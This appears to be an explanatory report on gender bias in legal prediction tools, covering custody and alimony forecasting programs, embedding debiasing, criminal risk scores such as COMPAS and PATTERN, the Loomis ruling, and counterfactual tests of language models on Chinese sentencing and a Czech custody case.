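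Real programs use many facts, so they amplify a pattern mainly among cases that those facts cannot tell apart. Developers can also reverse the effect. Zambrano removed some of the mothers' cases from the training data and duplicated some of the others. In the first run, this made the three outcomes almost equally common, and in the second, mothers' cases made up 40 per cent. The general program, trained on many judges, then made these forecasts for 2,376 rulings it had not seen:

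| Outcome | Courts' decisions | Forecasts, first run | Forecasts, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 1,625 | 1,358 | 1,497 |
| Father | 513 | 669 | 590 |
| Shared | 238 | 349 | 289 |

The program named the mother less often than the courts did, which is the opposite of amplification. In the first run, 318 of its 385 errors were cases in which the court had chosen the mother. Zambrano rebalanced the data to help the program recognise the rarer outcomes, not because there was evidence that fathers deserved to win more often, so the difference does not mean that the program had corrected a bias.

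### From forecasts to settlements and new records

Forecasts could affect future court records, because parents and lawyers negotiate based on what they expect a judge to do. Suppose 1,000 couples disagree about custody, and judges would choose the mother in 65 per cent of cases. Half consult a tool that always predicts a ruling for the mother, and they settle on that basis. The other half go to court.

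- Settled cases with the mother as main carer: 500
- Decided cases with the mother as main carer: 500 × 0.65 = 325
- Mother's share of all cases: 825 ÷ 1,000 = 82.5 per cent

If developers then train a new tool on all 1,000 cases, even one that reports probabilities will give the mother an 82.5 per cent chance, although judges still decide cases as they did before. This could happen wherever courts record agreements as decisions, as they do in Czech custody cases. In the French alimony data, judges would almost certainly have approved any amount that the spouses had taken from a forecast, and that amount would have entered the record.

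This feedback is a plausible risk but has not yet been observed. Muhlenbach and colleagues assume that forecasting tools would change legal practice if enough people used them, but they did not test this. Testing it would be difficult because court files rarely record whether a lawyer consulted a forecast. Researchers could instead compare settlements before and after a tool became available in some courts but not others.

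Forecasts might also make settlements less one-sided. Some Czech fathers never asked for shared care because they thought it was hopeless. A father who learns he has a 35 per cent chance might ask, which would bring settlements closer to what judges decide.

Forecasts can mislead negotiators even without gender bias. For the most accurate version of the alimony program, half of the errors were below about €3,430, but the average error was almost €16,000. Its forecasts averaged about €24,100, while actual awards averaged €33,700, so spouses who relied on it would tend to settle for too little. Muhlenbach and colleagues concluded that people could not fully trust the tool.

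### Models of individual judges

A program trained on many judges blends their habits. To find out how much this matters, Zambrano also trained a separate program for each of 13 judges with more than 300 rulings. These judges placed children with the mother in 58.1 to 75.2 per cent of their rulings.

Zambrano scored the programs using F1, which combines, for each outcome, the share of the program's forecasts that were right with the share of actual cases that it found. The best program for a single judge scored 92.85 per cent and the best general program 82.63 per cent, although the general one was trained on far more data. Zambrano concludes that judges have stable individual patterns that do not transfer well to other judges.

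The individual programs did not always do better than the general one. With one common method, four of the 13 did worse in the first run and two did in the second. The best program in the second run got 59 of 63 test rulings right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 98 per cent. Siblings also have separate rulings, so if one child's ruling was in the training data and another's was in the test, the program may have succeeded partly by recognising the family.

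The study does not show that any of the judges was biased. They worked in different towns and years, and their cases may have differed. A judge who heard many cases in which the father had not asked for custody would place more children with the mother, whatever the judge's own views. Programs like these could help investigate bias, because a researcher could run the same case through every judge's program with the parents' genders swapped.

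Since 2019, French law has prohibited reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Zambrano therefore replaced the names with random dictionary words before linking judges to outcomes. The ban protects judges from profiling, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a particular judge treats mothers and fathers alike.

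### Removing gender from legal language

Another approach is to change the embeddings a program uses to represent words. Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022), in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, applied *hard debiasing*, a method Bolukbasi and colleagues had introduced for general text. The method finds the direction in the embeddings that separates male words from female ones and removes it from words that should be neutral.

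Suppose each word has two numbers, the first of which measures gender. If "burglary" is (0.6, 0.8), the method sets the first number to zero, giving (0, 0.8), and then rescales to the original length of 1, giving (0, 1). Words such as "mother" keep their gender because it is part of their meaning. The method also adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that both are equally far from every neutral word.

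Sevim and colleagues tested this on a list of 57 words connected with crime. In Law2Vec, an existing set of legal embeddings, all but one of these words leaned towards men. They suggest this was because Law2Vec includes decisions of the US Supreme Court, and men commit more of the crimes that courts discuss. In the researchers' own embeddings, trained mostly on legislation, about as many crime words leaned towards women as towards men.

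After debiasing, the crime words showed almost no gender bias. The researchers also found that the debiased embeddings were still useful for predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

In a second, much less encouraging test, the researchers took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original leanings almost as well after debiasing as before.

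Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already found this problem in general embeddings. They argue that the gender direction can be used to measure bias but does not contain all of it, so removing only that direction mostly hides the bias. In the example above, "burglary" no longer has a gender component, but it may still be close to many other words that appeared in sentences about men. Those neighbours act as proxies for gender, just as parental leave does in a table of facts.

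Newer language models are harder to edit in this way, because the numbers they use to represent a word change with the sentence. In *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models*, Bozdağ, Sevim and Koç (2024) measured bias in legal versions of BERT using sentence templates containing crime words from an FBI database. They then tried to reduce it by training the models further on text from the European Court of Human Rights, and used LexGLUE, a set of legal language tests, to check whether the extra training had made the models perform worse.

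A model that scores better on such templates links crime with gender less strongly, but it will not necessarily treat men and women more equally in its forecasts, especially in a different field such as custody. Chalkidis and colleagues similarly argue that biased associations between words in embeddings may not affect how a program treats people, so they prefer to measure its errors on the legal task itself.

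Developers can also change the training text. *GRADIEND* (2025) describes *counterfactual data augmentation*, which swaps words such as "he" and "she" throughout the text and trains the model on a balanced collection. In a judgment prediction system, developers could add a copy of every case with the genders swapped and the outcome unchanged. Men and women would then win equally often on the same facts in the training data.

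This would stop the program from using gender directly, but not from using proxies. In the example of parental leave, parents who took leave would still succeed in 67 per cent of cases and the others in 45 per cent. Real mothers would still have better forecasts than real fathers, because more of the mothers took leave. The result is the same as if the developers had deleted gender.

### When gender is evidence

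Some cases depend on the gender of the people involved. A court cannot decide whether an employer paid a woman less because of her sex if the file does not say that she is a woman. Swapping the genders in a case about dismissal during pregnancy would make the pregnant employee a man. Under India's law on cruelty to wives, the same conduct can have different legal consequences for a husband and a wife.

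Other facts apply to both sexes but are more common for one sex. In Zambrano's data, the language model recorded abuse by the father in 6.9 per cent of rulings and abuse by the mother in 2.1 per cent. A developer who deleted abuse from the data because it is linked to gender would remove one of the most important facts about a child's safety. Parental leave can also be relevant if it shows who looked after the child.

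A link between a gendered word and an outcome is not enough to show bias. Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, searched 85,274 Swiss cases for potentially offensive or loaded words. In the training data, the court had approved 23.8 per cent of requests. "Hausfrau", the German word for housewife, appeared 144 times, 43.75 per cent of them in approved cases, but the Italian equivalent, "casalinga", was associated with dismissal.

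The Swiss court probably did not favour German-speaking housewives over Italian-speaking ones. German words for disabled people were also associated with approval, so "Hausfrau" may have been common in a type of case that often succeeded, such as claims for disability benefits. The statistics are also less certain than they look, because the researchers counted every appearance of a word, and a word can appear many times in one case.

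The words for "victim" in French and German were slightly associated with dismissal, and the trained program treated them as signs of dismissal even in cases that the court had approved. Wehnert and colleagues concluded that this was a quirk of legal language, not a social bias against victims. When a convicted person appeals and loses, the record shows a dismissal, although that decision may be what the victim wanted. The researchers had not identified which party was the victim. The program could still make a mistake by relying on the word, for example when the victim appeals.

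Asking whether the program gives a fact the same weight for everyone is more useful than asking whether the fact is linked to gender. Zambrano's form has separate entries for the father's addiction and the mother's, so the program can learn to penalise one more than the other. Developers could instead label the parents by their role in the case, for example as the parent who appealed and the parent who responded. An alimony program could use "higher earner" and "lower earner" instead of "husband" and "wife".

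With these labels and no other clues to gender, a man and a woman with the same recorded facts would get the same forecast. If the judges had been biased, the forecasts would match past rulings less well, so developers who choose the most accurate program would tend to reject this design. The records would also still contain proxies for gender. But the labels would work for same-sex couples, who have been able to marry in France since 2013 and whose divorces do not fit a program that expects one husband and one wife.

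## Risk scores and the question of whether to use gender

Unlike judgment prediction, which forecasts a court's decision, a criminal risk score estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again, usually within two or three years. Police rearrest women less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores gender tends to overstate women's risk. A tool that uses gender can avoid this, but it will then give a man a higher score than a woman with the same record.

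### What goes into a score and who uses it

The best-known tool is COMPAS, which rates people from 1 to 10. Northpointe, now Equivant, designed it for prison and probation staff. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, notes that the COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 questions, some of which staff answer from official records. The risk scores depend mostly on criminal history, and less on factors such as drug use and criminal friends.

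Some judges consult risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. By 2016 several American states also required judges to receive a risk assessment before sentencing, and others allowed it, according to *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court. Federal probation officers use a risk tool called the PCRA to decide who needs the most intensive services. Federal prisons use another, PATTERN, to help decide how quickly prisoners earn credits towards early release.

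### Calibration

A score has *calibration* if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, express this as an equation. For gender, it is:

Pr(Y = 1 | score, gender) = Pr(Y = 1 | score)

Here Y is 1 if the person reoffends. The equation means that once you know someone's score, also knowing their gender doesn't change your estimate of their risk.

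Suppose 80 men and 20 women have the same score, and 50 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women reoffend. That is 40 men and 7 women, or 47 of the 100 people. A tool that ignores gender will put everyone's risk at 47 per cent. This overstates the women's risk by 12 percentage points but understates the men's by only 3, because most of the people in the data are men.

Now suppose a judge detains everyone whose risk is at least 40 per cent. Corbett-Davies and Goel set such a threshold by dividing the harm of detaining someone by the benefit of preventing a crime, so 40 per cent would be right if the benefit were two and a half times the harm. The judge would detain all 100 people using the gender-blind tool, but would detain the 80 men and release the 20 women using a calibrated one, although the men's and women's records look the same.

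Developers can restore calibration by adding gender to the calculation or by building separate scales for men and women. They can also keep one scale and tell judges that a given score means a lower risk for a woman. In each case, a man and a woman who are otherwise alike receive different risk estimates.

### Evidence from federal supervision and Florida

Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested the PCRA, which does not use gender, on 14,310 federal offenders. They had expected little gender bias, but among people with a "moderate" score of 10 to 12, the chance of a new arrest was 37 per cent for women and 52 per cent for men, according to *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, Palo Alto University's summary of their 2016 article. At any given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested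 for a violent one.

The PCRA still predicted arrests well within each gender. A tool can therefore rank women correctly by risk but overstate the risk for all of them. The study does not show that the PCRA led to needless imprisonment, because federal courts do not use it for sentencing.

Much of the evidence on COMPAS comes from one county. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women there with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, reanalysed the same data, dividing people into high and low risk:

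| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new crime within two years | 36% | 47% |
| Charged again, among those rated high risk | 51% | 64% |
| Not charged again, among those rated low risk | 76% | 67% |

A high-risk rating therefore meant a lower risk of reoffending for women than for men. But COMPAS's error rates, another common measure of fairness, were about the same for both. Among women, it wrongly rated 32 per cent of those who did not reoffend as high risk and missed 39 per cent of those who did.

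Both results can be true because men reoffend more often. Out of 1,000 women, about 357 are charged again, and COMPAS rates 217 of them as high risk. It also rates 206 of the other 643 as high risk, so 217 of the 423 high-risk women (51 per cent) are charged again. With the same error rates, COMPAS would rate about 286 of 1,000 men as high risk correctly and 170 wrongly, so 63 per cent of the high-risk men would be charged again. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot have both equal error rates and ratings that correspond to the same chance of reoffending in each group.

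*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) states that COMPAS is calibrated for gender, but Downey's figures contradict this. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) also found that COMPAS erred mostly by scoring women too high and men too low.

The Broward data have a flaw that affects all these percentages. Barenstein found that ProPublica correctly dropped people it could not follow for two years if they had not reoffended, but wrongly kept those who had. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. If COMPAS's error rates stayed the same after correcting this mistake, about 40 per cent of high-risk women and 55 per cent of high-risk men would have been charged again, a gap at least as wide as before.

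Another study of COMPAS, by the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton, covered 6,172 people arrested in the same county in the same years, according to Research Outreach. Agreement among several studies of Broward County shows that the result does not depend on one researcher's method, but COMPAS may perform differently elsewhere.

### Other tools and newer tests

*Comparing meters to yards*, a much larger study by Zachary Hamilton, used records of 241,596 young people from ten states to compare ways of building a risk tool. Versions that ignored gender were likely to rate girls' risk too high. Including more girls in the data or weighting both genders equally did not solve the problem, but using separate versions for girls and boys did.

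The problem is smaller for some tools. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial, includes a score for the risk of violence. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) tested it on data from Kentucky and found that men and women with the same score reoffended at similar rates, though the men's rate was consistently a little higher. In an expert paper for UN Women, Buchman (2025) writes that the PSA encourages harsher treatment of men. The Kentucky results don't suggest that the score overstates men's risk compared with women's, but judges could still respond to it more harshly when the defendant is a man.

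PATTERN has separate scales for men and women. In its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, the National Institute of Justice (2024) tested them on 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. It counted anyone whom police arrested again or who returned to federal custody within three years:

| Risk level | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
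| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| Everyone | 46.8% | 31.4% |

The gaps at the first three levels are 2 to 3 percentage points, much smaller than the PCRA's 15-point gap among people with moderate scores. But even with separate scales, a label can mean different things for men and women, because officials also have to decide where "high" begins. On PATTERN's scales for violent crime, 38.7 per cent of high-risk men were arrested for violence, compared with 21.4 per cent of high-risk women, though fewer than 60 women had that label.

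PATTERN's error rates differ widely between men and women, unlike those of COMPAS. Its general scales rated 29 per cent of men who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 11 per cent of such women. They rated 30 per cent of men who did reoffend as minimum or low risk, compared with 64 per cent of such women. Eligible prisoners at the two lower levels can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, while other eligible prisoners can earn only 10. Among people who would not reoffend, men are therefore more likely than women to miss the extra credit.

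Recent research has not settled how widespread the problem is. Downey's 2025 analysis uses the old Broward data. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn's *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (2025) examined PATTERN's neutrality by race and ethnicity, as the law requires, and so did the official review. In 2016 Skeem and colleagues wrote that researchers had tested few tools for gender bias, and that it was unclear whether the LSI-R, a much-studied tool that also leaves out gender, overstated women's risk.

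### Rearrest and unequal policing

All these comparisons treat a new arrest or charge as a sign of a new crime. Suppose 60 out of 100 men and 60 out of 100 women with the same score commit another crime, but police arrest 50 of the men and only 35 of the women. The recorded rates will be 50 and 35 per cent, as in the earlier example, although the women were just as likely to offend. A tool calibrated to these data would give women lower risk scores because police had been more lenient towards them.

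Corbett-Davies and Goel call this *label bias* and discuss it mainly in relation to race. Police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use, so a tool that predicts arrests can overstate Black people's risk of offending. They note that developers often try to avoid this bias by predicting arrests for violence, where researchers believe the problem is smaller.

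Unequal policing is thought to affect arrests for violence less than arrests in general, but the research behind that belief concerns race. If the same is true for gender, unequal policing is unlikely to explain the whole gap between men and women, because the PCRA study found a wider gap for violent arrests than for arrests in general. However, victims may be less likely to report violence by women.

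Federal prisons are working with the University of California, Berkeley, on data about new convictions, which could eventually replace arrests in PATTERN. Using convictions would exclude arrests that did not lead to a conviction. It would still miss crimes that the police never discovered, and it would add any bias in the decisions of prosecutors and courts.

### State v. Loomis

In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers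 gender* (2016).

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, or fair legal procedure. He could not check how the tool worked because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him as an individual, and that it took gender into account.

The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it might count being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the questions were the same for everyone, and that the tool then compared each person with others of the same gender.

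If being male added to the score, it made Loomis look more dangerous. If COMPAS instead compared him only with men, who tend to have longer criminal records, it probably made him look less dangerous than a comparison with everyone would have. Comparing people only with others of their own gender also doesn't produce calibrated scores, because a woman whose score is higher than 70 per cent of women's may be much less likely to reoffend than a man whose score is higher than 70 per cent of men's.

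The court upheld the sentence unanimously without resolving this disagreement. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. In its view, using gender "promotes accuracy", which benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It also held that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

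The court was right that ignoring gender can make scores less accurate, but it had little evidence that COMPAS used gender in a way that made them more accurate. It acknowledged that nobody had yet completed a study testing COMPAS on Wisconsin offenders. One justice wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and criticised the court for refusing to accept a brief from Northpointe.

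Under the ruling, judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may, however, use the scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. This makes the first limit hard to apply, because a high score can remove an offender's chance of being diverted.

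Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe keeps the formula secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin
- its developers did not design it for sentencing

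None of the warnings mentions gender, so a judge could follow the ruling without learning that the same score may mean different risks for a man and a woman.

### Arguments for and against using gender

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that judges should treat people with the same risk alike, and should use gender if this makes the estimates more accurate. They write that a decision rule that accounts for gender could let judges in Broward County detain fewer people, especially women, without making the public less safe. On this view, a gender-blind score discriminates against women by holding them to a stricter standard.

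The objection to using gender is that a defendant is not responsible for how other people of the same gender behave. In the earlier example, 40 of the 80 detained men would not have reoffended, yet they would stay in jail while women with the same records went home. Calibration alone does not prevent this. A tool that gave every man in Broward County a risk of 47 per cent and every woman 36 per cent would be calibrated, even though it ignored everything they had done.

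American constitutional law gives this objection some support. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the difference with statistics, but the court refused to let generalisations about each gender's drinking decide the case. Loomis cited *Craig* but did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee on which that ruling was based. A review in Jotwell, an online legal journal, suggests that he might well have won if he had.

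The review discusses an article by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that such a result would be wrong because women have suffered most of the injustice based on gender, and removing gender would compound it by harming them further. The argument is weaker in criminal sentencing than in many other areas, because courts already tend to give women shorter sentences than comparable men.

Accuracy does not always justify using gender but not race in a risk score. Skeem and colleagues could defend that distinction on accuracy grounds for the PCRA, because a given score meant roughly the same risk for Black and White offenders but not for men and women. But PATTERN's general scales overstate the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with White ones. If accuracy were enough to justify using a trait, PATTERN should use race too and lower those prisoners' scores. Someone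 who accepts gender but rejects race in a tool like this needs another reason, such as the history of racial discrimination or the stricter constitutional limits on using race.

A compromise would be to lower women's scores without raising men's. In the earlier example, a gender-blind tool puts everyone's risk at 47 per cent. Officials could reduce the women's figure to 35 per cent and leave the men's at 47, although the men's true rate is 50. No man would then get a higher score because of his gender, but men would still be worse off than women with the same record. Skeem and colleagues cite a similar argument that reduced punishment for lower-risk women can be fair if men's punishments remain proportionate to their crimes and prior convictions.

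Even this adjustment could go too far if judges already make their own. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotal evidence that some judges mentally discount women's scores. If a court introduced a calibrated tool without telling them, these judges might discount scores that the tool had already adjusted.

Developers could also look for the facts that explain why women reoffend less often. If a tool recorded those facts accurately, gender would add nothing to its forecasts and could be left out. Some of the facts might be proxies for gender, but they would at least describe the individual. *Report on the relevance of gender and other sensitive characteristics* (Tsvetilova, 2025) describes the EU-funded FAIR-PReSONS project, which aims to build a reoffending tool that is both "bias-free" and "gender-sensitive". Unless the tool's forecasts are nearly perfect, its designers will have to choose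 whether to make its scores mean the same for men and women or to make its error rates equal for them.

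## Tests of language models on sentencing and custody

People can ask a chatbot a legal question even if its developers never trained it to predict court decisions. Researchers use counterfactual tests to find out how gender affects the answers. The results depend on the task. In tests on Chinese criminal cases, most of the models that responded to the defendant's gender gave women longer sentences. In a Czech custody case, three of four models gave a mother with a problem, such as heavy drinking, more time with her children than the facts of the case seemed to explain. When models judge personal conflicts, they tend to blame men more.

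### 1,100 Chinese judgments in 177,100 versions

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe a sentencing test called JudiFair in *LLMs on Trial*. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and 65 traits, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's religion and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The traits have 161 possible values in total, and the researchers made one version of each judgment for each value, or 177,100 versions. The versions for the defendant's gender differ in only one sentence, which says that the defendant is male, female or non-binary.

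The researchers told each model to act as a judge who knew Chinese law and to give a sentence in months. When they varied a trait, they left out crimes for which that trait is legally relevant. For example, they did not vary the defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because the crime can depend on holding public office. They tested 16 models, 15 of them at a *temperature* of zero, the setting that makes a model's answers least random.

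They measured three things:

- inconsistency, the share of judgments in which the answer changes when a trait changes
- bias, a change that tends to go in one direction
- unequal error, a difference between groups in how far the model's sentences are from the real ones

A model can be inconsistent without being biased. If describing the defendant as a woman added six months to half the sentences and took six months off the other half, the average sentence would stay the same even though every answer changed.

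To measure bias, the researchers used a regression, a calculation that estimates how one quantity changes with another. For gender, it is:

ln(S + 1) = γ + α₁ × Female + α₂ × Non-binary + β + ε

S is the sentence in months, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns percentage changes into amounts that can be added. "Female" is 1 in the version with a female defendant and 0 in the others, and "Non-binary" works the same way. γ is a constant, β is a separate number for each judgment, and ε is the remaining variation. Because β accounts for everything that stays the same across the versions of a judgment, α₁ is the average difference between the female and male versions of the same case. If α₁ is 0.108, S + 1 is about 11.4 per cent higher for women (e^0.108 = 1.114), so a 60-month sentence for a man would be about 67 months for a woman.

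The models changed their answers in over 15 per cent of cases on average. The mean of the individual models' figures is higher, about 21 per cent, because two models changed their answers more than half the time. The other 13 averaged 15 per cent. Some of these changes are random, since a model can answer the same question differently even at a temperature of zero.

Fourteen of the 15 models showed significant bias when all the traits were considered together. For each model, the researchers compared each of 96 values with a reference value, such as "female" with "male". They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 per cent of the time, so an unbiased model would have about 10 significant results. The models had between 12 and 39, and chance could easily explain only the result of 12. This is strong evidence that irrelevant facts affect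 the models' sentencing, but it does not show that gender does.

### Sentences for men and women

The appendix to the study gives separate results for gender. At least nine of the 15 models changed their sentences significantly when the defendant was a woman instead of a man. Chance alone would produce one or two. The percentages below come from converting the study's coefficients:

| Model | Developer | Sentences for women, compared with men |
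|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | Google | 11.4% longer |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | 11.0% longer |
| Mistral Nemo | Mistral | 8.1% longer |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | DeepSeek | 7.5% longer |
| GLM 4 Flash | Zhipu | 5.7% longer |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | Google | 4.2% longer |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | 2.8% shorter |
| Phi 4 | Microsoft | 3.0% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 4.4% shorter |

Six models gave women longer sentences and three gave them shorter ones, and the increases were mostly larger than the reductions. Two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, differed in direction, with the smaller one giving women longer sentences and the larger one giving them shorter sentences. A court or law firm therefore could not assume that a test of one version applied to another.

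Some models also changed their sentences according to the gender of the judge or prosecutor, which should have no bearing on sentencing. At least five models responded to the judge's gender, and four of them gave sentences 2 to 6 per cent shorter when the prompt described the judge as a woman. One small model, LFM 7B, gave sentences about 14 per cent shorter when the prosecutor was a woman, a bigger change than any in the table.

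These effects are small compared with the models' overall errors. On average, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months, or 219 per cent of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the models to assume that any mitigating fact not mentioned, such as surrender or remorse, did not exist.

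The same harshness helps explain the results on unequal error. Describing the defendant as a woman increased the average error of Qwen2.5 7B by 10 months and reduced that of Qwen2.5 72B by about 3 months. When a model's sentences are already too long, lengthening them usually increases the error and shortening them usually reduces it.

The results do not show that Qwen2.5 7B is less accurate for real women. Each judgment contains only the sentence the court gave the real defendant. If that defendant was a man, the error for the female version is the difference between the model's sentence for a woman and the court's sentence for a man. To test accuracy for each gender, researchers would have to compare the unaltered cases of real men and real women.

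### Claims about human bias and accuracy

Hu and colleagues write that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human courts, and give the example that models which respond to gender generally treat women more leniently, as people do. But six of the nine models in their appendix gave women longer sentences, which contradicts this example.

The human study cited is also a poor comparison, because that 2007 article by Monica McCoy and Jennifer Gray is about jurors' decisions in a child sexual abuse case, not how judges set sentences. American, French and English evidence does show that judges give women shorter sentences on average, and six of the models went against that pattern. A proper test of the claim would need an estimate of how Chinese judges treat men and women in comparable cases.

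Another of their examples is doubtful. They cite research showing that Chinese courts punish defendants with rural household registration more heavily, and say the models tend to do the same. But JudiFair varied whether the defendant's registration was local, not whether it was rural. The appendix lists four models whose sentences changed with this, and two of them gave outsiders longer sentences while two gave shorter ones.

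The researchers also report that more accurate models tended to be more biased. The correlation between a model's average error and its number of significant biases was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no relationship.

Much of this correlation depends on one model, LFM 40B, which was wrong by 111 months on average and changed its answers in 59 per cent of cases, yet had the fewest significant biases. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could plausibly be due to chance with only 14 models. DeepSeek R1-32B, which had the smallest average error, had fewer biases than the average model.

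Counting significant results also makes erratic models look fairer than they are. Suppose two models each lengthen women's sentences by 5 per cent, but one gives steady answers and the other's answers vary widely at random. A statistical test will detect the bias in the steady model but may miss it in the erratic one. Hu and colleagues recognise that randomness may hide bias. This effect could explain much of the pattern they found.

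The JudiFair models, most of which are general-purpose, show no sign that more accurate models are more biased on gender. Of the two with the smallest errors, DeepSeek R1-32B and Phi 4, one lengthened women's sentences and the other shortened them. Accuracy may still come with more bias in a program trained to imitate biased courts.

### A Czech custody case

Harašta and colleagues tested language models with a question that a separating parent might ask a chatbot. They described a couple in Brno with two school-age children and asked what percentage of time the children should spend with each parent under Czech law. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. In both versions, the second parent had taken parental leave and looked after the children full-time until 2019.

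The last sentence of each prompt gave one parent one of nine problems: depression, heroin use, heavy drinking, secret debts, gaming through the night, injuring the children, injuring the other parent, controlling the children's friendships and messages, or moving the children to Prague without consent. The researchers ran every combination 20 times on four models, 2,880 runs in total. About 13 per cent of the runs produced no usable answer.

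When the problem was violence towards the other parent, the models gave the violent parent these average shares of the children's time:

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 2% | 22% | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 41% | 34% | 40% |

GPT-5 nano gave a violent Eve 20 percentage points more parenting time than a violent Adam. Without names, the parent in Eve's position received 10 points less than the parent in Adam's. The names therefore seem to have made a large difference, but the model's answers varied so much that the 20-point gap has a rough 95 per cent range of 3 to 37 points. The reported average and spread of Eve's figures imply that at least one run gave her about 70 per cent of the time.

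Llama 3.3's results show why the version without names is necessary. The model gave Eve 6 points more than Adam, but it also gave Parent2 6 points more than Parent1. The gap was the same without the names, so it must have come from something else in the description.

A model might give Eve more time because she had taken parental leave and been the main carer, which a court could also take into account. The order of the parents might also matter, since Adam and Parent1 always come first and language models can be sensitive to the order of information. So might differences in age and income, as the second parent is three years younger and earns 55,000 crowns a month instead of 59,000.

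Subtracting the gap between Parent1 and Parent2 removes the effect of these facts, but it may also remove some gender bias. A model could infer from the parental leave and lower income that Parent2 was the mother, and favour her for that reason. The neutral version would then already contain gender bias, and the subtraction would understate it. The researchers acknowledge these problems. They could have separated gender from past care by letting Adam take the leave in half of the runs, and tested the effect of order by sometimes putting Eve first.

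Averaged over all nine problems, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Model | Eve minus Adam | Parent2 minus Parent1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Llama 3.3 gave Eve less time (41 per cent) than the neutral baseline, Parent2 (42 per cent), although Harašta and colleagues write that all four models gave Eve more.

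Claude's result needs particular caution because all of its advantage for Eve came from four problems: injuring the children, injuring the other parent, controlling the children and moving them. For the other five, Adam and Eve received almost the same average share, though Eve received much less than Adam when the problem was heroin (5 per cent of the time, against 19).

Eve's recorded average is 67 per cent of the children's time when she injures them, which would be a strange result for a model to give. When she is violent towards the other parent, her recorded share is 68 per cent, close to what the innocent parent received in the other versions. The script may have recorded the wrong parent's share in some runs. This would be difficult to check because the researchers did not keep most of the raw answers.

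The scenario in which the children are moved to Prague shows how much the facts of a case can matter. Gemini gave Eve 74 per cent of the time after such a move and Adam 33 per cent, a gap of 41 points. The gap was still 23 points when no names were given, so more than half of it did not depend on the names.

The researchers reported only averages and spreads, without tests of statistical significance. Repeating a prompt 20 times measures only how much a model's answers to that prompt vary. All the answers concern one couple, and the results might differ for a family with younger children or a father who had stayed at home.

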